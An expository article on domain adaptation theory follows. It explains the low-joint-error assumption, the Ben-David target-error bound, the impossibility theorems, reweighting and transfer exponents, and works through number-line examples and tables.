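# Can one simple labelling rule fit two domains? The low-joint-error assumption in learning under distribution shift

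## What does it mean for one simple rule to fit two domains?

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that studies how models trained on one body of data can work on another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses a spam filter as its example. An email provider has a large collection of mail from its current users, marked as spam or not spam, and wants a filter for a new user whose mail looks different. The collection should help, provided that users generally agree on what is spam. Theorists express this condition mathematically as the low-joint-error assumption, which holds when a single rule, among those the learning algorithm can choose from, makes few mistakes on both the current users' mail and the new user's. The assumption matters most to someone who wants a guarantee about a model's errors on unlabelled data, because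 such guarantees usually rest on it or a similar assumption.

### Domains, rules and errors

The source is the distribution that supplied the labelled training data, and the target is the distribution on which the model has to work. In most of the theory, the developer has labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled inputs from the target. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) still uses this setting. An input, written x, may be an email, a photograph or a row in a table, and its label is usually 0 or 1. The labelling function, written f or y*, is the true rule that gives each input its label.

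In this literature, a domain is a distribution of inputs together with a labelling function. Two domains can differ in which inputs occur, in how inputs are labelled, or in both. The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives a hypothetical example of both, in which spam by 2023 contains new phishing schemes and new language, and people's definition of spam has also changed.

No learning algorithm searches through every conceivable rule. It picks one rule, or hypothesis, from a limited set, the hypothesis class H. All linear classifiers on some given list of features form such a class. The source error of a hypothesis h, written ε_S(h), is the probability that h disagrees with the source labelling function on an input drawn from the source, and ε_T(h) is the same thing for the target. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of the two that any one rule in the class achieves:

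λ = min over h in H of [ ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ]

If λ is 0, some rule in H labels both domains perfectly. If λ is 0.05, the best rule in H has error rates on the two domains that add up to five percentage points. One of those rates is the error on the target domain, so a developer without target labels cannot compute λ and has to assume something about it. When Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues compared their theory with experiments on product reviews in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, they left λ out of the calculation and gave as their reason that it is small for many adaptation tasks.

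### An example on the number line

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number, so you can check every quantity by hand. Source inputs are uniform on the interval from -1 to 0, and the label is 1 above -1/2 and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are uniform on the interval from 1 to 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 otherwise.

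Let H be the class of thresholds, which are rules that cut the line at one point and predict 1 on one side and 0 on the other, with 1 allowed on either side. One threshold fits the source perfectly, and another fits the target perfectly.

| Predict 1 when | Source error | Target error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > -1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x < 3/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| -1/2 < x < 3/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

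No threshold does better than the two in the table. A threshold has only one cut, which cannot fall inside both the source and target intervals. In a domain without the cut, the rule predicts the same label everywhere and is wrong half the time, because half of each domain carries each label. So λ is 1/2 for thresholds. The rule in the last row has two cuts, one for each domain, and makes no mistakes. It belongs to the class of intervals, where a rule predicts 1 between two chosen points and 0 outside them, so λ is 0 for that class.

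Each domain alone is about as simple as a learning problem can be, but one simple rule may still not fit both. The source labels rise from 0 to 1 as x grows, while the target labels fall from 1 to 0, so a rule that fits both has to switch from rising to falling somewhere in the gap between them. If one linear model does very well on the source and a separately trained one does very well on the target, a developer still has no evidence that a single linear model does well on both.

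It also makes no sense to call a shared rule simple without naming the class. In the example, λ falls from 1/2 to 0 when intervals replace thresholds, though the data stay the same. Swapping the labels, so that the rules predict 0 inside an interval and 1 outside it, raises λ again. Zhao and colleagues put the joint error of this class at 1, but a direct calculation gives 1/2, which the rule that predicts 0 from -1 to -1/2 attains. On either figure, the class contains no good shared rule, although its rules are exactly as complicated as the interval rules that work.

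Adding rules to a class H can lower λ but never raise it, so enlarging H makes the assumption easier to satisfy. But a larger class also contains more rules that fit the source and mislabel the target. A developer would learn almost nothing from the assumption that some rule of unlimited complexity fits both domains.

The class in turn depends on the representation, meaning the features that a system computes from the input before it fits a simple classifier. In the example, we can replace x with its distance from 1/2, z = |x - 1/2|. In both domains, z runs from 1/2 to 3/2 and the label is 1 exactly when z is below 1, so a single threshold on z fits both domains. A linear classifier with the two features x and x² can also fit both, because the interval rule is the linear condition x² - x - 3/4 < 0 in those features.

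An early paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, described a good feature representation as a crucial factor in domain adaptation. Recent work relies heavily on features. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) use linear classifiers as their simple rules. These classifiers act on either the features of a deep neural network tuned on the source domain or the network's output scores. A rule that is linear in such features may be a very complicated function of a photograph's pixels. Features can also do harm, because a training method that forces the two domains to look alike may leave no shared rule, even if the raw inputs allowed one.

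### Low joint error and covariate shift

Readers who come from statistics will know a different assumption, covariate shift, under which the inputs (covariates) have different distributions in the two domains but the label given an input has the same distribution in both. Covariate shift does not guarantee that H contains a rule that fits both domains well, because the true labelling function, although shared, need not belong to H.

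In the number-line example, the two labelling formulas are compatible because each applies only to inputs from its own domain, and the domains do not overlap. They seem to conflict because the source formula, extended to the right, would label the entire target 1. The interval rule agrees with each formula on its own domain, so covariate shift holds, but λ for thresholds is still 1/2.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a harsher case, in which evenly spaced points on a line alternate between target and source. Every source point has the label 0 and every target point the label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both domains. A constant prediction is perfect within each domain, and the two sets of inputs can lie arbitrarily close together. With six points in each domain, as in the paper's drawing, a direct count gives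 5/6 as the joint error of the best threshold, and this error approaches 1 as the number of points grows.

Another of their constructions is the reverse case, in which covariate shift fails but λ is small. Let source inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, with the label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and the label 1 everywhere else. Let target inputs be uniform between 0.99 and 1, all with the label 0. Covariate shift fails completely, because every target input would have the opposite label in the source. Yet the threshold that predicts 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it is right on the whole target and wrong on one per cent of the source, so λ is only 0.01. Few source inputs fall in the region where the domains disagree, so a rule can get them wrong with little effect on its source error. The 2010 theory of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues accordingly requires only that one rule be good on both domains,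 not that the two labelling functions be identical.

Covariate shift has a further weakness, which Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also point out. When there are far more possible inputs than sampled ones, as with emails or photographs, the same input will hardly ever occur in both samples. Any labels are then consistent with covariate shift, so a developer could not refute it even with a fully labelled target sample. With that same sample, however, the developer could estimate λ for a class of modest size.

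### A missing rule and a rule not found

Suppose a developer trains a threshold on plenty of source data from the number-line example. The threshold ends up near -1/2, and the model mislabels half of the target. No threshold labels both domains well. Any threshold that did better on the target would do worse on the source by at least as much, so neither more source data nor a better optimiser can help.

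If the developer switches to intervals, a perfect shared rule does exist. The source data fix the interval's left end at -1/2 but leave its right end b free, since every b above 0 gives no source errors. If b lies between 1 and 2, the target error is the distance from b to 3/2; for any other b above 0, it is 1/2. An algorithm that returns the shortest interval containing the source points with label 1 puts the right end at 0, so it predicts 0 on the whole target and mislabels half of it.

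The target error is the same as before, so it can't distinguish the two failures on its own, but the remedies differ. With intervals, a handful of target labels would be enough to locate the right end of the shared rule. With thresholds, target labels would let the developer learn a good rule for the target, but that rule would no longer fit the source. Finding a rule that fits both would require changing the class or the features. Poor performance after a shift is also weak evidence against the low-joint-error assumption, because λ describes the best rule in the class and training may have returned a different one.

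The source can still be useful when the joint error λ is large. Blitzer and colleagues note the case of exactly reversed labels, where the target label is 1 whenever the source label would be 0. A classifier trained on the source does badly on the target, but anyone who knew of the reversal could get the target labels by flipping the source labels. The joint error measures only how well one rule can fit both domains unchanged, not whether the source contains useful information.

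### Why source labels are not enough

Source labels carry no information about regions where the source has no inputs. In the number-line example, the source has no inputs above 0, so no number of source labels can show how to label the interval from 1 to 2. If the target labels there were reversed, with 1 above 3/2 and 0 below, the source data and the unlabelled target inputs would stay the same. At each target point, any rule is right under one of the two labellings and wrong under the other, so its two target errors add up to 1 and at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

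Ben-David, Luu and colleagues build their impossibility proofs on pairs of labellings like this one. Their results apply to every algorithm that lacks target labels, even those that use unlabelled target inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg conclude that nobody can bound error under distribution shift without some assumption. They argue that this is also true of methods that predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled data, because anyone who relies on such a method implicitly assumes that whatever made it work in past experiments will hold for the next shift.

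The low-joint-error assumption rules out some of the candidate labellings. Suppose the class is intervals and λ is 0. The reversed labelling is then impossible, because no single interval can give the label 1 just below 0, the label 0 between 1 and 3/2, and the label 1 again beyond that. The remaining labellings give 1 up to some point between 1 and 2 and 0 from there on. Without the assumption, any rule the developer picks could be wrong everywhere on the target. With it, the interval from -1/2 to 3/2 is wrong on at most half of the target, wherever the true cut lies. That worst case is still no better than random guessing, so the classical bound on target error also needs a measure of how far apart the two sets of inputs are.

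## How does the assumption enter a bound on target error?

The 2010 theory of Ben-David and colleagues bounds the target error of every rule h in the class H by a sum of three terms:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

The first term is the rule's source error. The second is half the HΔH-divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of inputs are, and the third is the joint error. If all three are small, h makes few mistakes on the target, even though the developer has no target labels to check this. The low-joint-error assumption is that the third term is small. This is the only term on the right-hand side that depends on target labels.

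### The divergence

Let h and h' be two rules from H. Write ε_S(h, h') for the probability that they disagree on an input drawn from the source, and ε_T(h, h') for the same probability on the target. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest difference between these probabilities that any pair of rules in H produces:

d_HΔH = 2 × max over h, h' in H of | ε_S(h, h') − ε_T(h, h') |

Half the divergence is therefore the largest difference itself, and it lies between 0 and 1. The definition involves no labels.

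Ben-David and colleagues first prove a similar bound with an older measure, the L1 distance, which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any event. They replace it with the HΔH-divergence because nobody can estimate the L1 distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it counts differences between the domains that hardly affect the rules in H. The alternating points of the previous section are an example of the second problem. The two domains have no point in common, so their L1 distance is 2, the largest possible value. But two thresholds disagree either on an interval or on everything outside one, and any interval contains almost as many source points as target points. With six points in each domain, half the HΔH-divergence is only 1/6.

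### The proof

The proof uses the triangle inequality for disagreement. If the only labels are 0 and 1, and rules a and c label an input differently, any third rule b must disagree with one of them on that input. So the rate at which a and c disagree is at most the rate for a and b plus the rate for b and c.

Let h* be the rule in H with the smallest joint error. The triangle inequality on the target, with h* in the middle, gives

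ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)

The last term is a disagreement between two rules in H, so the definition of the divergence lets us move it to the source at a known price:

ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH

A second triangle inequality, now on the source, splits the disagreement into two errors:

ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*)

Putting the three lines together gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + [ ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) ]

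and the bracket is λ. The target error of h* enters in the first line and its source error in the third. Nobody has to find h*; the proof only needs it to exist. It does have to belong to H, because the second line applies only to pairs of rules in H. This is why the true labelling function cannot simply take its place.

The term λ cannot be dropped from the bound. In the six-point example, the rule that always predicts 0 has no source error and is wrong on the entire target. Half the divergence is 1/6 and λ is 5/6, so the bound is exactly 1, the true target error. Without λ, the bound would be only 1/6.

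### What the theory's authors expected of λ

Ben-David and colleagues call small λ "the most relevant case for domain adaptation". In the earlier version of the theory, Blitzer and colleagues expected λ to be small for tasks such as recognising faces under new lighting, understanding new speakers and parsing text from new genres. The 2010 article's reason for expecting this in language tasks is that parts of speech, syntax and positive or negative sentiment stay largely stable from one kind of text to another. This stability is a better argument for a shared labelling function than for a small λ, since that function need not be close to any rule in H.

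For large λ, both papers conclude that a developer cannot expect to find a good target classifier by minimising source error. This follows directly from the definition. The two errors of any rule in H add up to at least λ, so

ε_T(h) ≥ λ − ε_S(h)

A rule in H with almost no source error must have a target error of nearly λ or more, so its target error is high when λ is large. When λ is small, such a rule is guaranteed a low target error only if the divergence is also small.

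### The number-line example

In the example, source inputs lie between -1 and 0 and target inputs lie between 1 and 2. One threshold rule predicts 1 below 1/2 and 0 above it, and another predicts 0 on both domains. They disagree on every source input and on no target input, so half the divergence is 1 for thresholds. It is also 1 for intervals, because one interval can cover the source while another lies outside both domains. The table adds the class that contains only the two constant rules, "always 0" and "always 1".

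| Class H | Lowest source error | Half the divergence | λ | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Thresholds | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Intervals | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No error rate can exceed 1, so all three bounds are vacuous. Intervals satisfy the low-joint-error assumption perfectly, but the developer still gets no guarantee because the divergence term alone is at least 1. The threshold and the interval trained in the previous section both had a true target error of 1/2.

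The bound becomes useful when the domains overlap. Suppose the target inputs lie between -0.9 and 0.1 instead, and the label is 1 above -1/2 in both domains. The threshold at -1/2 then makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0. The largest difference comes from the interval from -1 to -0.9, which contains a tenth of the source inputs and none of the target inputs, so half the divergence is 0.1. A threshold with a source error of 2 per cent therefore has a target error of at most 12 per cent.

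### The trade-off in choosing H

Enlarging the class never increases λ, but it never reduces the divergence either, because the larger class contains more pairs of rules that might disagree more often on one domain than on the other. Zhao and colleagues note that the divergence between any two domains is 0 when the class contains only the constant rules and equals the full L1 distance when it contains every possible rule.

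*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect with source and target samples that are thoroughly mixed. A linear classifier fails to separate them, but a non-linear one does so fairly well, so their divergence is much larger under the richer non-linear class.

A rich enough class can recognise the domain. Suppose images come from two hospitals whose scanners leave different marks, and the class H contains every rule of the form "apply g to images from the first scanner and g' to images from the second", with g and g' taken from some simpler class that includes the constants. The joint error λ of H is then the lowest source error plus the lowest target error in the simpler class, with a separate rule for each. A small λ would show only that each hospital's task is learnable, even if the two tasks were unrelated. Half the divergence would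 be 1, because two rules in H can disagree on every image from one scanner and agree on every image from the other.

A milder version of this occurs on the number line. Let H consist of unions of two intervals. If the target labels are 1 below 3/2 and 0 above, some rule in H fits both domains perfectly, and if the labels are reversed, another rule in H does. Since λ is 0 under both labellings, knowing that λ = 0 doesn't help the developer choose between them. With single intervals, λ = 0 rules out the reversed labelling, as the previous section explained. The assumption is informative only if some plausible target labellings would violate it.

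### What a developer can estimate

A developer can estimate the source error from labelled source data. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by finding the classifier that best separates source inputs, labelled 0, from target inputs, labelled 1. If it mistakes 10 per cent of source inputs for target inputs and 20 per cent of target inputs for source inputs, half the divergence is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The classifier must pick out a region where two rules in H disagree, and the set of such classifiers is richer than H itself.

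Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes, so researchers train one on an easier objective. This biases the estimated divergence downward, because the trained classifier can miss some of the difference between the domains.

Blitzer and colleagues tried such an approximation on Amazon product reviews, with clothing reviews as the target. They trained a linear classifier to separate the domains and derived a distance from it that runs from 0 for indistinguishable domains to 1 for perfectly separated ones. Reviews of kitchen appliances were at a distance of 0.336 from clothing, electronics at 0.447, DVDs at 0.715 and books at 0.780, and more distant sources gave higher target error. The distances were useful for ranking the sources but not as error bounds. Blitzer and colleagues note that for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above 1/2,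 the error of random guessing.

Finite samples add a further term. With m unlabelled inputs from each domain and an estimated divergence d̂, the bound holds for all rules in H at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, in the form

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂ + 4 √[ (2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ] + λ

Here V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that rules in H can label in every possible way. Thresholds have V = 2, so with δ = 0.05 the square-root term is 0.26 for 10,000 inputs per domain and 0.03 for a million. Linear classifiers on 1,000 features have V = 1,001, and the term is still 0.68 with a million inputs per domain. Collecting more data shrinks this term but does not change λ.

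Source labels and unlabelled target inputs are not enough to determine λ. Reversing the target labels on the number line leaves both unchanged but raises λ for the class of single intervals from 0 to 1/2. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) compares domain adaptation with causal inference because success in both often depends entirely on assumptions about unobservable quantities. Redko and colleagues mark a non-estimable term in two thirds of the bounds they list, so the difficulty is not unique to this bound.

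### Other ways to write the third term

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, compare two rules instead of looking for one compromise. Let h_S be the rule in H with the lowest source error and h_T the one with the lowest target error. Their bound, for 0/1 labels, is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T) + ε_S(h, h_S) + ½ d_HΔH + ε_S(h_S, h_T)

The derivation starts with the triangle inequality on the target, which bounds the target error of h by the target error of h_T plus the disagreement between h and h_T. Measuring that disagreement on the source instead adds at most half the divergence to the bound. A second triangle inequality then bounds the source disagreement by the disagreement between h and h_S plus that between h_S and h_T. The assumption is now slightly different, because the class must contain a good target rule and that rule must mostly agree with the best source rule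 on source inputs. A developer without target labels can check neither condition.

The bound of Mansour and colleagues is tighter than the bound with λ when one rule h* is best on both domains but imperfect on each. Suppose h* errs on 10 per cent of inputs in each domain, the divergence is 0, and training returns h* itself. The bound of Mansour and colleagues is then 10 per cent, which equals the true target error. The bound with λ is 30 per cent, because it includes the error of h* twice on the source and once on the target. This case is common in practice, since noisy labels alone keep the best rule from being perfect.

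Neither bound is always tighter than the other. Suppose h_S never errs on the source, h_T never errs on the target, the two disagree on half of the source, and a third rule errs on only 5 per cent of each domain. For h_S, the bound with λ then adds at most 0.1 to the divergence term, while the bound with two rules adds 0.5. The divergence term is at least 0.4 here, so neither guarantee is very useful. Mansour and colleagues also define their divergence for other measures of error, which extends the theory from classification to predicting numerical quantities.

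Zhao and colleagues wanted to remove λ altogether, objecting that it is usually intractable to compute for hypothesis classes used in practice and makes the bound very loose. The third term in their bound is instead the rate at which the two labelling functions differ, on source inputs or on target inputs, whichever is lower. This term doesn't depend on H, and it is zero under covariate shift.

This bound is stated for any class of rules, but the alternating points contradict it. The domains there share a labelling function, so the new term is 0, and the bound implies that the rule "always 0" has a target error of at most 1/6. Its actual target error is 1. The triangle-inequality argument works if H contains the target labelling function. But then that function is a candidate for h*, with no target error and a source error equal to the difference between the labelling functions, so λ is at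 most that difference. The same reasoning applies if H contains the source labelling function. For 0/1 labels, the original bound is therefore at least as tight whenever this argument works, and the need for a shared rule in H reappears as the condition that H contains one of the labelling functions.

### Using a few target labels

Having some target labels lets a developer train on both domains at once and provides evidence about λ.

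Ben-David and colleagues weight the target error by α and the source error by 1 − α. The weighted error then differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d_HΔH + λ), so the assumption matters less as the target's weight grows. In the Amazon experiments, Blitzer and colleagues set λ to 0. Their approximation implied that with 3,130 target labels, even unlimited source data from DVD reviews would not be worth using. If λ were 0.1, the same formula would lower that threshold to about 1,900 labels.

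The second use is easiest for a single rule chosen in advance. Suppose a rule errs on 2 per cent of a very large source sample and on 4 per cent of 500 fresh target examples. A standard confidence bound puts its target error below 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so λ is at most about 0.115. But the developer has now measured that rule's target error directly and hardly needs a bound for it. Showing that λ is large is harder, because every rule in H must have a large combined error on source and target. The number of labels needed grows with the VC dimension, as it does when learning a target rule from scratch.

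Redko and colleagues describe a 2019 analysis, which Redko co-wrote, as the first to show how to estimate λ consistently from some target labels, so that the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate. The analysis treats the source and target labelling functions as probability distributions over the inputs and represents the ideal joint rule as their barycentre, a kind of average of the two. This method doesn't require choosing a hypothesis class beforehand, so the result need not equal λ for the class a developer uses.

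Researchers with fully labelled benchmarks can use λ to compare features. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a comparison of features from ResNet-50, an image network pre-trained in the ordinary way, with features from a domain-adversarial network. The domain-adversarial network learns features meant to make source and target indistinguishable. The lowest joint error was much higher on its features than on those from ResNet-50.

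## If one rule fits both domains, why can learning still fail?

A rule that fits both domains may exist even if the data don't show which rule it is. In the number-line example, source inputs lie between -1 and 0 and are labelled 1 above -1/2, while target inputs lie between 1 and 2. Let H be the class of intervals, and consider two possible targets, one labelled 1 everywhere and one labelled 0 everywhere. The interval from -1/2 to 2 makes no mistakes on the source or the all-1 target, and the interval from -1/2 to 0 makes none on the source or the all-0 target, so the joint error λ is 0 in both cases.

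The developer sees the same labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs in both cases. Any rule they choose therefore has a target error of at least 1/2 in one case, as with the reversed labels in the first section. Choosing the rule at random does no better on average, because every rule's two target errors add up to 1.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David and colleagues generalized this argument in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small λ and a small divergence. The bound in the previous section shows that the last two together are enough. The theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

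One theorem shows that learning can fail even when covariate shift holds and the joint error λ is small. For any ε > 0, there is a source distribution and a distribution of target inputs such that every algorithm fails for some labelling. Under that labelling, covariate shift holds and λ is at most ε, but with probability at least 1/2 the algorithm returns a rule whose target error is at least 1/2. This is true for samples of any size. The probability of 1/2 comes from having two candidate labellings. For any samples the algorithm receives, its rule has a target error of at least 1/2 under one of the two, so one of them must produce such failures at least half the time.

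The theorem applies even to thresholds, which are far less flexible than intervals. If λ were exactly 0 and the source contained both labels, as in the number-line example, the source data would determine the threshold and hence every target label. The construction avoids this by allowing a little source error. In the first section's example, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with the label 0 only between 0.97 and 0.99, and target inputs lie between 0.99 and 1. With all target labels 0, λ was 0.01. If they are all 1 instead, the rule "always 1" errs only on 2 per cent of the source, and λ is 0.02. Narrower strips bring both values as close to 0 as you like.

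The all-0 target still violates the covariate shift assumption. Ben-David and colleagues fix this by replacing the inputs above 0.99 with alternating source and target points. The domains then have no inputs in common, so the assumption holds under both labellings.

The other theorem assumes covariate shift and a small divergence, and its proof uses only the alternating points from the first section. With the source points labelled 0 and the target points labelled 1, λ is close to 1 for thresholds. Labelling the target points 0 as well lowers λ to 0 without changing the developer's data or the divergence. The low-joint-error assumption would distinguish these two cases, since it excludes the all-1 target. The theorem holds for any class of finite VC dimension when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

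Ben-David and colleagues call a small λ and a small divergence "necessary", but only in a worst-case sense. If a developer assumes covariate shift and just one of the two, any algorithm will fail on some task, although many other tasks may be easy. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) give an easy task in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the same threshold labels both. Half the divergence is 1/2 by the definition used here, so the classical bound cannot guarantee a target error below 1/2. But no region is more than twice as likely in the target as in the source, so a rule that errs on 1 per cent of the source errs on at most 2 per cent of the target.

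### When reweighting helps and when it harms

Under covariate shift, a natural remedy is to give more weight to source examples that resemble target inputs. Write p_S(x) and p_T(x) for the probabilities of an input x in the two domains, and give each source example the weight w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x). For any rule h and shared labelling function f,

Σ p_S(x) w(x) [h(x) ≠ f(x)] = Σ p_T(x) [h(x) ≠ f(x)]

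where the bracket is 1 if h is wrong on x and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side is the weighted source error and the right-hand side is the target error, so training on weighted source data amounts to training on the target. The equation needs every target input to have some probability in the source and the same label there.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on the two targets between 0.99 and 1. Ordinary training finds the threshold at 0.97, which has the lowest source error and predicts 0 on the whole target. Reweighting keeps only the source examples above 0.99, which are all labelled 1, so the trained rule predicts 1 there.

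| True target label | Target error without reweighting | Target error with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two rows have identical training data, so no check on those data can show whether reweighting will help. A developer who was certain of covariate shift could rule out the second row, but not once alternating points replace the inputs above 0.99, because both rows then satisfy covariate shift. The exact weights also no longer exist, because the domains share no inputs. Mansour and colleagues proposed choosing weights that minimise the divergence instead, but this method would still favour the source points above 0.99 and learn to predict 1.

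### Failure when the source covers the target

All of these constructions place target inputs where the source has none, or almost none. Urner's thesis *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (2013) calls failure under such circumstances unsurprising. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, asked what happens when the source misses no important part of the target. They measured this with the weight ratio

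C = min over x with p_T(x) > 0 of [ p_S(x) / p_T(x) ]

and required C to be at least 1/2. They also assumed covariate shift and gave the learner a class of VC dimension 1 containing a rule with no target error. As Urner describes the problem, the algorithm only has to decide whether the target is all 0 or all 1, and a single target label would reveal the answer.

Without that label, the problem can need enormous samples. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the result for a domain of |X| possible inputs, with s labelled source examples and t unlabelled target inputs. No algorithm can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, where ε + δ < 1/2, if

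s + t < √[ (1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X| ]

For a million possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 775. That is modest, but there are far more than a million possible emails or photographs. Urner also gives a version for points in Euclidean space with a smooth labelling function, where the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A construction shows why the size of the domain matters. The possible inputs come in pairs, and a coin toss for each pair decides which member is labelled 1 and which is labelled 0. The source is uniform over all inputs. The target is uniform over either the inputs labelled 1 or the inputs labelled 0. Each target input is then half as likely in the source as in the target, so C is 1/2.

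A target input helps the developer only if the source sample contains that input or its partner. Otherwise its label depends on a coin toss, and the source data contain no information about the result. The chance that the two samples contain such a match is at most 2st/|X|. With a million possible inputs and 100 examples from each domain, this bound is 2 per cent. With 1,000 from each, the expected number of matches is two, and one match is enough to label every target input because they all have the same label.

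The difficulty therefore lies in estimating the weights from samples. Earlier guarantees for reweighting assumed that the learner is given the weights p_T(x)/p_S(x), which is why, as Urner explains, they do not contradict the hardness result. In the paired example, a learner that knew the weights could discard source examples of weight 0 and read the answer from any remaining example.

Ben-David and Urner also proved that, under additional assumptions, sample sizes close to the lower bound are sufficient, and most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs. The number of source labels needed then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way, not on the size of the domain. Their algorithm uses the target sample to decide which source examples to keep. In the paired example, a sample of half a million target inputs would cover about 63 per cent of all possible target inputs. Ten labelled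 source examples would then have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one input from that sample.

The tiny class in this theorem fits only the target. Each constant rule is wrong on half of the source, so λ for the class is 1/2. The true labelling function is right on both domains, but a class that contained this function for every outcome of the coin tosses would have VC dimension |X|/2. The theorem therefore does not show that learning can fail when a small class has low joint error and the source covers the target.

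### How slowly a shared rule can transfer

Source data may also identify the shared rule, but very slowly. Hanneke and Kpotufe measure this with the transfer exponent. Let E_S(h) be the excess source error of h, meaning its source error minus the lowest source error in H, and define E_T(h) in the same way for the target. A number ρ > 0 is a transfer exponent if some constant c satisfies

E_T(h)^ρ ≤ c · E_S(h) for every h in H

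and the smallest such ρ describes the transfer best. If ρ is 1, the excess target error is at most proportional to the excess source error. If ρ is 3, the guarantee on target error improves tenfold only when the source error falls a thousandfold. For intervals in the number-line example, some rules have no source error and a large target error, so no finite ρ works.

In one of their examples, the same threshold is perfect in both domains, but transfer is still slow. In a version with concrete numbers, inputs lie between -1 and 1, and the label is 1 above 0 in both domains. The target is uniform. Half of the source is uniform below 0. The other half lies above 0 but thins out towards 0, so that the source probability of the stretch from 0 to t is t³/2. A threshold placed at t instead of 0 has a source error of t³/2 and a target error of t/2.

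| Threshold | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.0004% | 1% |

Here λ is 0, covariate shift holds and the two domains cover the same range. But the source has few examples near 0, where they would be most useful, and ρ is 3. A model with a source error of only 0.05 per cent would still mislabel 5 per cent of target inputs.

Hanneke and Kpotufe then ask how well any algorithm can do with n_S labelled source examples and n_T labelled target examples. Up to constants and logarithms, the best excess target error that an algorithm can guarantee is

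min { (V/n_S)^(1/((2−β_S)ρ)), (V/n_T)^(1/(2−β_T)) }

where V is the VC dimension and β_S and β_T run from 0 to 1, with higher values for less noisy labels. The first term is what the source sample achieves alone and the second is what the target sample achieves alone. Combining the samples therefore brings no large gain over using the better one. The developer need not know which is better, because their algorithm searches among rules that do nearly as well as possible on the target sample and returns the one with the lowest source error.

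*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets the exponent ρ in terms of effective sample size, with n_S source examples about as useful as n_S^(1/ρ) target examples. At ρ = 3, a million source labels are about as useful as a hundred target labels.

Transfer can be easier in one direction than the other. If the two domains in the last example swap roles, the exponent falls from 3 to 1, because the source is now the uniform domain, which has plenty of examples near the boundary. The HΔH-divergence is the same in both directions, so it cannot show this difference. The exponent can even be below 1 when the source examples are concentrated near the boundary, and source labels are then more valuable than target labels.

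The exponent depends on unknown quantities, but unlabelled target inputs can help show whether the trained rule might do badly on the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe consider all rules that fit the source data about as well as the trained rule, and find the one that disagrees with it most often on target inputs. If this disagreement is small and the best source rule is also best on the target, the trained rule must be close to the best one. In the number-line example, the disagreement can be 1 because one interval rule with no source error labels every target input 1 and another labels every target input 0.

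*A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) builds on the weak modulus of transfer, the largest excess target error among rules whose excess source error is at most ε. In the example with ρ = 3, it is (2ε)^(1/3)/2. When the source is uniform from 0 to 2 and the target is uniform from 0 to 1, it is at most 2ε. For intervals and an all-1 target, it is 1 even at ε = 0.

### Conditions that restore learning

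A bounded weight ratio is the most direct remedy. Under covariate shift, as Ben-David notes, the target error of any rule is at most its source error divided by C. A similar bound uses λ and does not need covariate shift. Let h* be the rule with the lowest joint error. The proof follows the classical one, except that dividing by C replaces adding half the divergence:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)
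≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) / C
≤ ε_T(h*) + [ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) ] / C
≤ [ ε_S(h) + λ ] / C

The last step holds because C is at most 1. For example, the target error is at most 6 per cent when C is 1/2, the source error is 2 per cent and λ is 1 per cent. When λ is 0, driving the source error to 0 also drives the target error to 0. The classical bound guarantees this only if the divergence is also 0.

Ben-David points out that such a guarantee may be meaningless if the source error cannot reach 0. In the reweighting example, the source puts 1 per cent of its probability where the target puts all of it, so C is 0.01, and λ is 0.01 or 0.02. Dividing by C turns even these small errors into a bound above 1. An adversary who can choose the target inputs can make C even smaller.

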